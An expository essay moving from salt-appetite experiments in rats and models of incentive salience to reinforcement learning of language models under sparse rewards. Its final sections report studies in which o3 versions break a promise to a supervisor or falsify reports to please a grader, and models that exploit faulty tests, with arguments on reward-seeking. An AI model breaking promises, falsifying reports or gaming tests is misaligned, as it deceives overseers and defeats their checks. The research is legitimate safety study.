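| 13 | salt appetite, for the first time | approach from the first presentation |
| 18 | sodium balance restored | attraction partly reversed |

The rats did not taste the strong solution again until after this test on day 13. They then showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure, such as licking their paws, as on any earlier day. But tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. The change on day 18 also came without another taste of the strong solution.

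The experiment used only twelve rats, but the effect was large and nearly all of them showed it. Robinson and Berridge caution that the sugar lever may have taught the rats to treat levers as attractive. Training rats with only the salt lever would test this.

In the terms used for Bailey's experiments, this is revaluation, because the rats had tasted the salt dozens of times and only its value was new. They must have learned the connection between lever and salt, since it was arbitrary. But they had had no chance to learn that salt is valuable when the body is short of sodium. They presumably inherited that from wild ancestors, which often ran short of sodium, much as the simulated prey inherited a fear of predators.

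### Models of the change

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains why two standard kinds of learner would fail this test. A learner that stores only values would keep its negative value for the salt lever until it tasted the salt again. A learner that plans with a model of the world could predict that salt follows the lever, but if it had learned the value of salt from experience, all its memories of strong salt would be bad.

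Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add the body's current state to the calculation. *Incentive salience* is their term for the pull that a signal exerts on an animal, which they distinguish from the pleasure of the reward itself. They calculate it as

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t,\kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the learned reward associated with the signal, and $\kappa$ represents the relevant bodily state. It equals 1 if the state is the same as during training and is larger when the need is greater. The model has two versions:

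$$\tilde r = \kappa\, r_t \quad \text{(multiplicative)}, \qquad \tilde r = r_t + \log \kappa \quad \text{(additive)}$$

The multiplicative version works for hunger, where food changes from mildly to strongly attractive. It cannot explain the salt result, because a positive $\kappa$ never changes the sign of $r_t$. If the salt signal has a learned value of −1.3 and $\kappa$ rises to 5, multiplication gives −6.5, so the rat should avoid the lever even more. Addition gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, so the lever becomes attractive.

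Allowing $\kappa$ to be negative would also change the sign, but it would reverse the animal's ranking of different salt solutions, so that the most disgusting became the most attractive. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Addition raises all the values equally, so it preserves the order.

It is unsatisfying to multiply in some cases and add in others. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, show that multiplication is enough if a salty drink has more than one relevant attribute. A strong solution supplies sodium, which is good for a depleted rat, but also threatens to leave too much salt in the blood. Their formula is

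$$\tilde r = \kappa_{\text{Na}}\, r_{\text{Na}} + \kappa_h\, r_h$$

where the first term stands for the need for sodium and the second for the danger of too much salt. In their example, a moderate solution has $r_{\text{Na}} = 0.5$ and $r_h = 0$, while a strong one has $r_{\text{Na}} = 1$ and $r_h = -1$. The weight on the danger, $\kappa_h$, stays at 2.

| Need for sodium, $\kappa_{\text{Na}}$ | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
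|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

With a need of 3, the strong solution has become attractive but the rat still prefers the moderate one, as in the additive model. The two models differ in the last row, which follows from the same formula. Above a need of 4, a rat should prefer the strong solution, whereas in the additive model the order of preference never changes. Robinson and Berridge used only one strength of salt in training, so their experiment cannot decide between the models. A new experiment could do so by training rats with separate signals for two strengths and testing them at several levels of depletion.

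Both models describe how the value changes but leave open how an animal could learn the necessary quantities. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simple method. The animal learns a separate value estimate $V_i$ for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and weights each one by the current need $m_i$:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i\, V_i(x)$$

For salt, $V_i$ predicts only how much salt is coming, so the animal can learn it even while salt tastes disgusting. When the body runs short of sodium, $m_i$ becomes positive and the lever's value changes at once. In a simulation of the salt experiment, an ordinary value learner kept avoiding the lever, while a learner with separate estimates approached it.

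This resembles the successor features that let an agent switch between the valley and ridge routes, and it has the same limitation. Millidge and colleagues assume that animals have already evolved to track salt.

They also describe a version in which the current need scales learning as well as behaviour, because some animals appear to learn less about food when they are full. If the need were zero, the animal would learn nothing about that reward and could not respond quickly when the need arose. Bendig's well-fed rats still learned something about the food. This problem does not arise in the salt experiment, because strong salt mattered to the rats during training, though as something to avoid.

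Brain measurements also suggest that the signal and the need act together. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recent activity in nerve cells. In a region that contains dopamine neurons, the protein increased by more than 450 per cent when depleted rats saw the salt lever, but depletion alone caused no significant increase. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found a related effect with food. After rats had eaten their fill, a signal for food triggered less dopamine release, even though the signal had not been paired with food again. However, rats have been full before, so this result could depend on past experience, whereas the salt result apparently does not.

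### When rats have to taste first

In other experiments, rats did not adjust their behaviour to a new need as the salt-depleted rats did. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry food.

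Other rats first had sessions in which sugar water and pellets appeared with no lever or chain present. Rats that were thirsty during these sessions later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, while rats that had been hungry showed no preference. The rats apparently had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn how good it was in that state, a process called *incentive learning*.

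It is not always obvious whether an animal has already had the relevant experience. When Shipley and Colwill (1996) used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats preferred it without any such sessions. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result, which they attributed to weak sugar water tasting much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

Robinson and Berridge think the salt result differs because their rats responded to a signal, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to choose an action. A rat choosing an action relies on its memory of how good the outcome was, but a signal can bring back the taste itself, which the brain then evaluates according to the body's current state.

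Byrnes instead emphasises how soon the outcome follows. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew. In Dickinson and Balleine's experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the food tray and open a flap. He proposes that the brain makes two kinds of prediction. The first kind estimates how good a plan is overall and can cover distant outcomes, but it depends on past experience. The second kind predicts specific bodily events, such as the taste of salt, and fades quickly with delay or distraction. Inborn circuits respond to this second kind according to the body's current needs.

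The best evidence for this comes from an accidental comparison in a 1992 experiment by Balleine. Rats that had trained while hungry and were tested after eating their fill kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. Rats that had trained while not hungry and were tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The rats had learned both actions, so the difference between signals and actions cannot be the whole explanation. The smell of food near the flap might have been responsible, but a more systematic study in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

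Dickinson had a similar experience with watermelon. On holiday in Sicily, he ate some in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he set out to buy more, and felt ill only when he was close enough to see the melons. Byrnes has since said that his own account oversimplified this case, because after gagging on the melon, Dickinson would probably have felt queasy just thinking about it.

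One experiment seems to contradict Byrnes, because salt-depleted rats pressed a lever more even though they had to walk to the drink. Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) trained rats in a cage where one door led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, this was reversed. When the experimenters made the rats salt-depleted, both groups pressed the lever equally often, even though for one group it had only ever opened the door to plain water. Both groups pressed more than rats without a salt appetite, and more if they had tasted more salt water in training.

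The rats therefore had not worked out that pressing would bring them salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage made them expect salt, which excited them, and the lever was the most obvious thing to act on. The same applies to Robinson and Berridge's rats, who gained nothing from nibbling a metal lever. An inherited need can make the right signal attractive immediately, but the animal does not know from the need alone which action will satisfy it.

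### Does the salt result require built-in machinery?

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes argued that no learner could pass the salt test if it knew its reward function only through past rewards. The rats had never found strong salt pleasant, so ordinary reinforcement learning could not have taught them to seek it. They had no other rats to imitate and could not have had an inborn reflex to approach the lever, because its connection with salt was arbitrary.

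Byrnes proposes that a learned part of the brain predicts the taste of salt, and an inborn part gives a reward when the body needs salt and the learned part predicts its taste. The inborn circuit must therefore detect an expectation of salt, even though the patterns of activity involved differ from one rat to the next. In Byrnes's preferred explanation, another part of the brain learns to predict the signal from the taste buds. It can use any pattern that reliably comes before the taste, and its output always has the same meaning for the inborn circuit.

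Byrnes, who works on AI safety, is interested in the rats because of a similar problem in that field. A designer may want a learning system to pursue a goal in situations it has never encountered, and the rats seem to have received such a goal from their genes.

Byrnes accepted some of the objections that readers of the essay raised. One was that a planning agent would pass the test if it could apply its true reward function to imagined situations. The game-playing program AlphaZero can do this, but its successor, MuZero, has to learn what is rewarding from past rewards. Byrnes narrowed his claim but doubted that brains work like AlphaZero. An animal's reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several brain regions, and he could not see how the brain would reproduce all of that for an imagined situation.

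Millidge and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a learner that only has to predict the amount of salt and multiply it by the current need. They describe their method as a simple extension of ordinary value learning, which weakens the claim that the rats did something beyond reinforcement learning. But the extension works only if the salt component and the rule for weighting it are inborn, which supports Byrnes's main point.

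Other readers noticed that a reward for expecting salt would encourage a rat to sit and imagine salt. Byrnes changed his proposal so that the reward depends on the change in expectation. The rat gains when it begins to expect salt and loses the same amount if it stops expecting it. Similarly, an agent with a potential-based shaping reward gains nothing from that reward by walking in a circle. He later decided that this was probably the wrong explanation for the rats' behaviour towards the lever, since nibbling it was pointless and didn't look like a plan to get salt.

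In the discussion below the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea that evolution had installed a simple goal. Natural selection favoured rats that left more descendants, but rats have no concept of leaving descendants. They have complicated machinery that happens to make salt attractive in the right circumstances, and it looks simple to people only because they have similar machinery. Byrnes replied that he was comparing the designer with the genome, which builds the inborn circuits that guide learning, rather than with evolution as a whole. The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky was describing how poorly selection passes on its own criterion and Byrnes was describing how an inborn circuit can influence a learned model once both exist.

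Another commenter, Jennifer, thought the brain might need less elaborate machinery. Animals had chemical sensors for nutrients long before they had large brains. If the brain stores a nutrient profile for each food and compares it with the body's current shortages, a new shortage will immediately make different foods attractive. Byrnes largely agreed, but said this left out how a learned memory of a particular object becomes linked to an inborn list of nutrients, which he wanted to explain.

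Wirsig and Grill (1982) removed the neocortex from rats and found that they did as well as normal rats in a latent-learning task with the taste of salt. In 2020, Byrnes placed the learned model mainly in the neocortex and closely connected areas. He later included many other regions in the learning part of the brain, which fits this result better.

Byrnes himself has pointed out another possible explanation for the rats' behaviour, which he thinks is less likely but worth checking. The rats may at times have been slightly short of salt, eaten slightly salty food, and generalised from that experience, as Dickinson and Balleine's rats apparently did from water to weak sugar water. An experimenter could repeat the test with rats raised on a diet that never lets their sodium run low. If they still approached the lever when it first appeared, past relief from mild salt hunger could not be the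 reason.

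## Language models: behaviour that training never rewarded

A language model can learn about a reward before reinforcement learning begins, because it is first trained to predict the text of an enormous number of documents, some of which may describe what graders reward. These descriptions help only if they change what the model writes, because reinforcement learning can reinforce an answer only if the model produces it and it earns a reward.

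### When every answer scores zero

For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and a grader, often a program that checks the final result, gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The *advantage* of each answer is

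$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This is a policy-gradient update with the group's average reward as the baseline. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, warns that as a model improves, it can learn from a narrower range of questions.

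If each answer has a probability $p$ of being right, all $G$ answers in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. With groups of 16, this happens 19 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.1 and 98 per cent when $p$ is 0.001. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also proves that the expected learning signal shrinks in proportion to $p$ as success becomes rare.

A group of answers that all fail can still make the model worse. Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that when all rewards are equal, only this penalty affects the update, so the model may drift or even lose ability on the hardest questions.

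These tasks resemble the berry behind the thicket more than a dormant reward in the strict sense, because the grader would have rewarded a right answer all along. A fault in the program can also produce identical zeros. In a pilot run for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the training program did not give one part of the reward function the instruction it needed. That part scored zero without an error message, and training continued as if it did not exist.

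Whether a model "never succeeds" at a problem also depends on how many attempts it has made. A model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a success rate as high as about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected mathematics problems that a model had failed 128 times. With enough ordinary training, the model still found a rewarded answer to about 6 per cent of them.

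### What got training started

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a task without such occasional successes. A small language model received a list of links that formed a star with ten branches of length ten, and had to write out the path from the centre to a given node at the tip of one branch. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without mistakes would succeed one time in ten. The model they trained never succeeded, so it apparently could not follow a branch without making mistakes.

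Prakash and Buvanesh tried plain GRPO-style training and three methods meant for sparse rewards, and all four failed. VinePPO, for example, scores each step of an answer by how much it raises the chance of success, which it estimates by completing the answer several times from that point. If every completion fails, the estimate is zero both before and after the step, so the step scores zero. Another method estimates the chance of success with a second, more capable model. This produced non-zero scores at least half the time, but the model in training often ended up repeating the same characters or words. All four methods did work on stars with three branches of length three, which the model could already solve about 20 per cent of the time.

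Prakash and Buvanesh got training on the large stars to work by adding an equal number of stars with five branches of length five. Easier stars did not help. When the added stars had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When their branches had length two, it learned to look the answer up directly in the list. A mixture of all four kinds worked, so the experimenter did not need to know in advance which kind was useful.

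One of the more capable models in this study trained only on the five-branch stars, but reached about 65 per cent accuracy on the ten-branch stars, for which it had never received a reward. A model trained on both kinds reached about 85 per cent, so most of the ability to solve the ten-branch stars came from generalisation.

Giving partial credit is another way to get learning started. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, had a model write programs in an invented language for a puzzle game in which a factory sorts robots by their coloured tape. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. The model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training with GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward.

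Sun and colleagues then rewarded the fraction of tests passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, still solving almost no puzzles completely. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

The size of the training batches helps explain why the first phase was useful despite producing so few solutions. Each step used 768 answers, so at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, about half of the steps would include at least one complete solution. The partial credit therefore only had to raise the success rate from almost zero to around this level. On a harder family of puzzles, it failed to do so, and the model never found a complete solution.

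For each hard mathematics problem, Qu and colleagues took a human-written solution and looked for the shortest opening section that let the model finish the problem at least once. They used these sections as hints and trained the model on the problems both with and without them. The model also improved at solving the problems without hints. It solved about 13 per cent more hard problems than a model trained on a mixture of hard and easy problems.

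The model seems to have learned the route to the hint as well as what came after it. When Qu and colleagues instructed it not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint, it did better on problems with hints but worse on those without. They suggest that a model normally goes back over the earlier steps, which brings it to points it could also reach on its own.

Easy problems hindered learning in this study, which seems to contradict the result with the stars. A smaller test with one hard and one easy problem suggests why. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, but an unrelated one slowed it considerably, because training mainly improved the answers that were already earning rewards. Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast between two sets of practice puzzles of about equal difficulty. Practice at recognising patterns of colours prepared the model for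 the hard family, but practice at reading the colours as numbers did not. An easier task apparently helps only if it requires some of the same procedure as the hard one.

Other methods also try to make hard problems easier by the right amount. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a teacher model splits a problem into up to three easier ones and tries again if they do not help the student. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of each hint so that the model succeeds at a chosen rate. These methods need someone who already has a solution, and partial credit needs someone who can recognise progress, so neither approach works for a reward source that nobody knows about.

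A language model can sometimes get information from a failure that earned no reward, for example by reading an error message. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave a model records of its earlier attempts at 749 software tasks. Its success rate was 5.3 per cent without the records and 76.4 per cent with them. After training to act as it had with the records, the model solved 51.4 per cent of the tasks without them. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 17.7 per cent with almost ten times as many attempts. However, the researchers had searched for successful attempts at these tasks and kept them, so the experiment does not show how much the model could have learned from failures alone.

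### An unrewarded phase followed by rewards

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, asked whether language models learn without rewards, as rats do in an empty maze. They trained some models with GRPO rewards throughout, and first trained others without checking their answers. Giving every answer a reward of zero would have taught these models nothing, so Xiong and colleagues set the advantage of every answer to 1, which reinforced whatever the model wrote, right or wrong.

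The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | After unrewarded phase | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded phase, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

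All six models improved in the unrewarded phase, which is surprising because updates from equal advantages should nearly cancel out. If a model gives answer X 70 per cent of the time and answer Y 30 per cent, the simple policy-gradient rule raises the preference for X by 0.3 steps after each X and lowers it by 0.7 steps after each Y. The average change is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$.

The "unrewarded" phase contains a hidden reward for brevity, because the training formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. At the start of each update, this has the same effect as giving every answer a reward of 1 divided by its length. If an untrained model loses marks because it runs past the length limit or never states a clear final answer, shorter answers could raise its score without any new mathematical ability. This might explain why Llama 8B jumped from 23.0 to 64.4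 per cent on a test of school arithmetic. Comparing the length and format of its answers before and after the phase would test this.

Xiong and colleagues offer a theorem as their explanation. It gives the best update for each possible next token as

$$\pi^* = \min\big((1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}},\; \tau\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability in the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability in the reference model. The constant $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the update, and $\tau$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The theorem assumes that the better a token is, the higher its probability already is in the current model relative to the reference model. Under this assumption, the updated model is at least as good as the reference model.

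A model that is better than the reference model can still be worse than the current one. Suppose the reference model gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent, the current model gives it 60 per cent, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The formula limits the wrong token to 48 per cent, so the right one gets 52 per cent, which is better than the reference model but worse than the current model. At the start of training the two models are identical, and the formula changes nothing. The theorem therefore does not explain how the unrewarded phase could improve a model.

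The benefit of combining both phases is also uncertain. All six models scored higher with both than with rewards throughout, but usually by less than 2 points. Llama 3B's gain of 0.4 came from two small competition tests, with two more problems solved on each. Its average on the other four tests fell from 44.3 to 41.9. Xiong and colleagues report the best average score from each training run. Their settings list 500 steps for each kind of training, so the models with both phases apparently trained for twice as long, which would have given them more chances to reach a high score.

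The effect was larger for a 3-billion-parameter model that operates computers and phones. On one test, it chose the right type of action 38.3 per cent of the time before training and 67.3 per cent after the unrewarded phase, compared with 54.7 per cent after training with rewards throughout. A 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 55.7 to 57.7 per cent in the unrewarded phase. Xiong and colleagues suggest that small changes in training alter the behaviour of weaker models more easily.

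Rats in an empty maze learn where its corridors lead, but a language model that answers mathematics questions without feedback gets no such information, so its improvement probably has a different cause. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites an earlier finding that random rewards produced most of the usual gain from reinforcement learning in one family of models. Its experiment therefore includes a model trained on random rewards, and the researchers commit to withdrawing any result that this model matches. A similar control would be useful here, as would an unrewarded phase on unrelated questions, which would be like letting rats explore a different maze.

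### Acting on a reward known only by description

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model changes its behaviour after reading about a reward it has never received. The experiments mainly used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

The researchers trained the model to predict thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents about what graders reward. The documents never showed AI systems acting on this information, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. They didn't describe the reward in the prompt because the model might have treated the description as false or as a test.

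In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the results were ambiguous. A model that reads that graders like a certain style of code may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants behaviour $f$ and the other party wants the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates of $f$ in the two copies, the model's preference for the grader is

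$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the party each model was trained to please, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

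In the main test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to complete a programming task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task completed, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task completed | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
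| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise almost as often before it read any of the documents, so reading about a grader that rewards task completion preserved an existing habit. Reading about a grader that rewards honesty nearly eliminated that habit. Both effects occurred without any reward from the grader in the documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

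Højmark and colleagues also used morally neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 tests, the preference for the grader increased during training, while the preferences between the other parties changed relatively little. The result varied between tests, and in some the model seldom recalled what it had read. The researchers considered whether later versions had learned the documents better, but found that this did not adequately explain the increase.

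This is a response before first contact, but the late version of o3 had received rewards from graders throughout its training and may have learned to satisfy graders in general. In that case, the documents only had to indicate what a particular grader would reward. The salt-depleted rats also combined two kinds of knowledge, but they inherited the need for salt and learned the signal for it from experience. Højmark and colleagues mention that in 2025 Marks and colleagues trained language models on similar documents about the preferences of reward models, and that those language models also acted on what they had read.

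Descriptions may have less influence on what a model learns from later rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learn to exploit faults in their graders and then misbehave in unrelated ways. It trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such exploits as acceptable because they help developers find faults, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. This may be partly because the study put a marker at the start of each document and mixed in ordinary text. Højmark and colleagues dropped both practices to make the information easier for a model to recall in later tasks.

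### Do trained agents come to seek reward?

Suppose a person trains an AI system to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever the system puts rubbish in a bin. The system could get more reward by pressing the button itself, but it has never tried. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it will probably not learn to seek button presses. Reward strengthens whatever the system was computing when it chose the rewarded action, which is likely to be about rubbish and bins, and it can't strengthen button-pressing that has never happened.

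Turner thinks that proofs that a learner will find the best policy do not change this, because a real agent would not survive trying everything. The argument that training selects agents that get a lot of reward does not change it either, because training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If every rewarded action puts rubbish in a bin, training cannot favour a system whose goal is reward over one whose goal is tidy rooms.

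In a comment below the essay, one critic agreed that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but pointed out that training typically searches for policies that achieve high reward. Højmark and colleagues give a reason why this could favour reasoning about reward. Working out what the grader wants is useful in almost every task, unlike a narrower motive such as wanting tidy rooms, so it helps more often as training becomes more varied. Turner acknowledges that varied tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward in this way, but adds that they would equally strengthen any other motive that leads to the same actions.

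The experiments with zero initial success support Turner's first premise. Correct answers existed, but the models did not learn to produce them until an attempt, hint or easier task led to a reward. The star tasks qualify this, because they show that a model can also learn a procedure on one task and use it on another that has never rewarded it. A system that learned to exploit a faulty test in one program might therefore try something similar elsewhere.

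Turner's argument also depends on what the system is computing when the reward arrives. He accepts that training can strengthen reasoning about reward if the agent is already doing it then. He had not analysed systems that start as language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders. On tests designed to reveal such reasoning, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of cases. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings that its model Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of the grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Reasoning about graders thus occurs during training and can contribute to reward, which is when Turner would expect it to grow.

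His argument about selection holds only while reward and the intended behaviour coincide. Højmark and colleagues examined a model that others had trained to earn rewards by exploiting faulty tests instead of doing the task properly. In one test of coding style, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model with similar training, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

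These results do not show that the models want reward for its own sake. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Højmark and colleagues measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, which is a broader property. A model could score highly because it values approval, habitually satisfies tests, or wants to avoid further changes to its goals. Their experiment also had no equivalent of the button, which would give the model a reward however the grader judged its work.

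An agent that understands the button may have a reason not to press it. Turner argues that a system that cares about tidy rooms would foresee that pressing the button could make it care about the button instead, leaving the rooms untidy. Steven Byrnes similarly argues that an agent with foresight may decline to try something it expects to change its goals, much as a person who has only heard about an addictive drug may refuse it. Knowing about a reward by description could therefore help an agent avoid it as well as find it. The o3 experiments do not test this, because breaking a promise posed no obvious threat to the model's goals.

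Such an agent would have to be very consistent. If a model tried an exploit only once in 100,000 answers, a run of 1,000 steps with 768 answers each would still include about eight attempts. A successful exploit would have an advantage of zero if the other 15 answers in its group were all right, and the full 3.9 if they were all wrong. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare exploit most strongly on problems that the model cannot solve without it.
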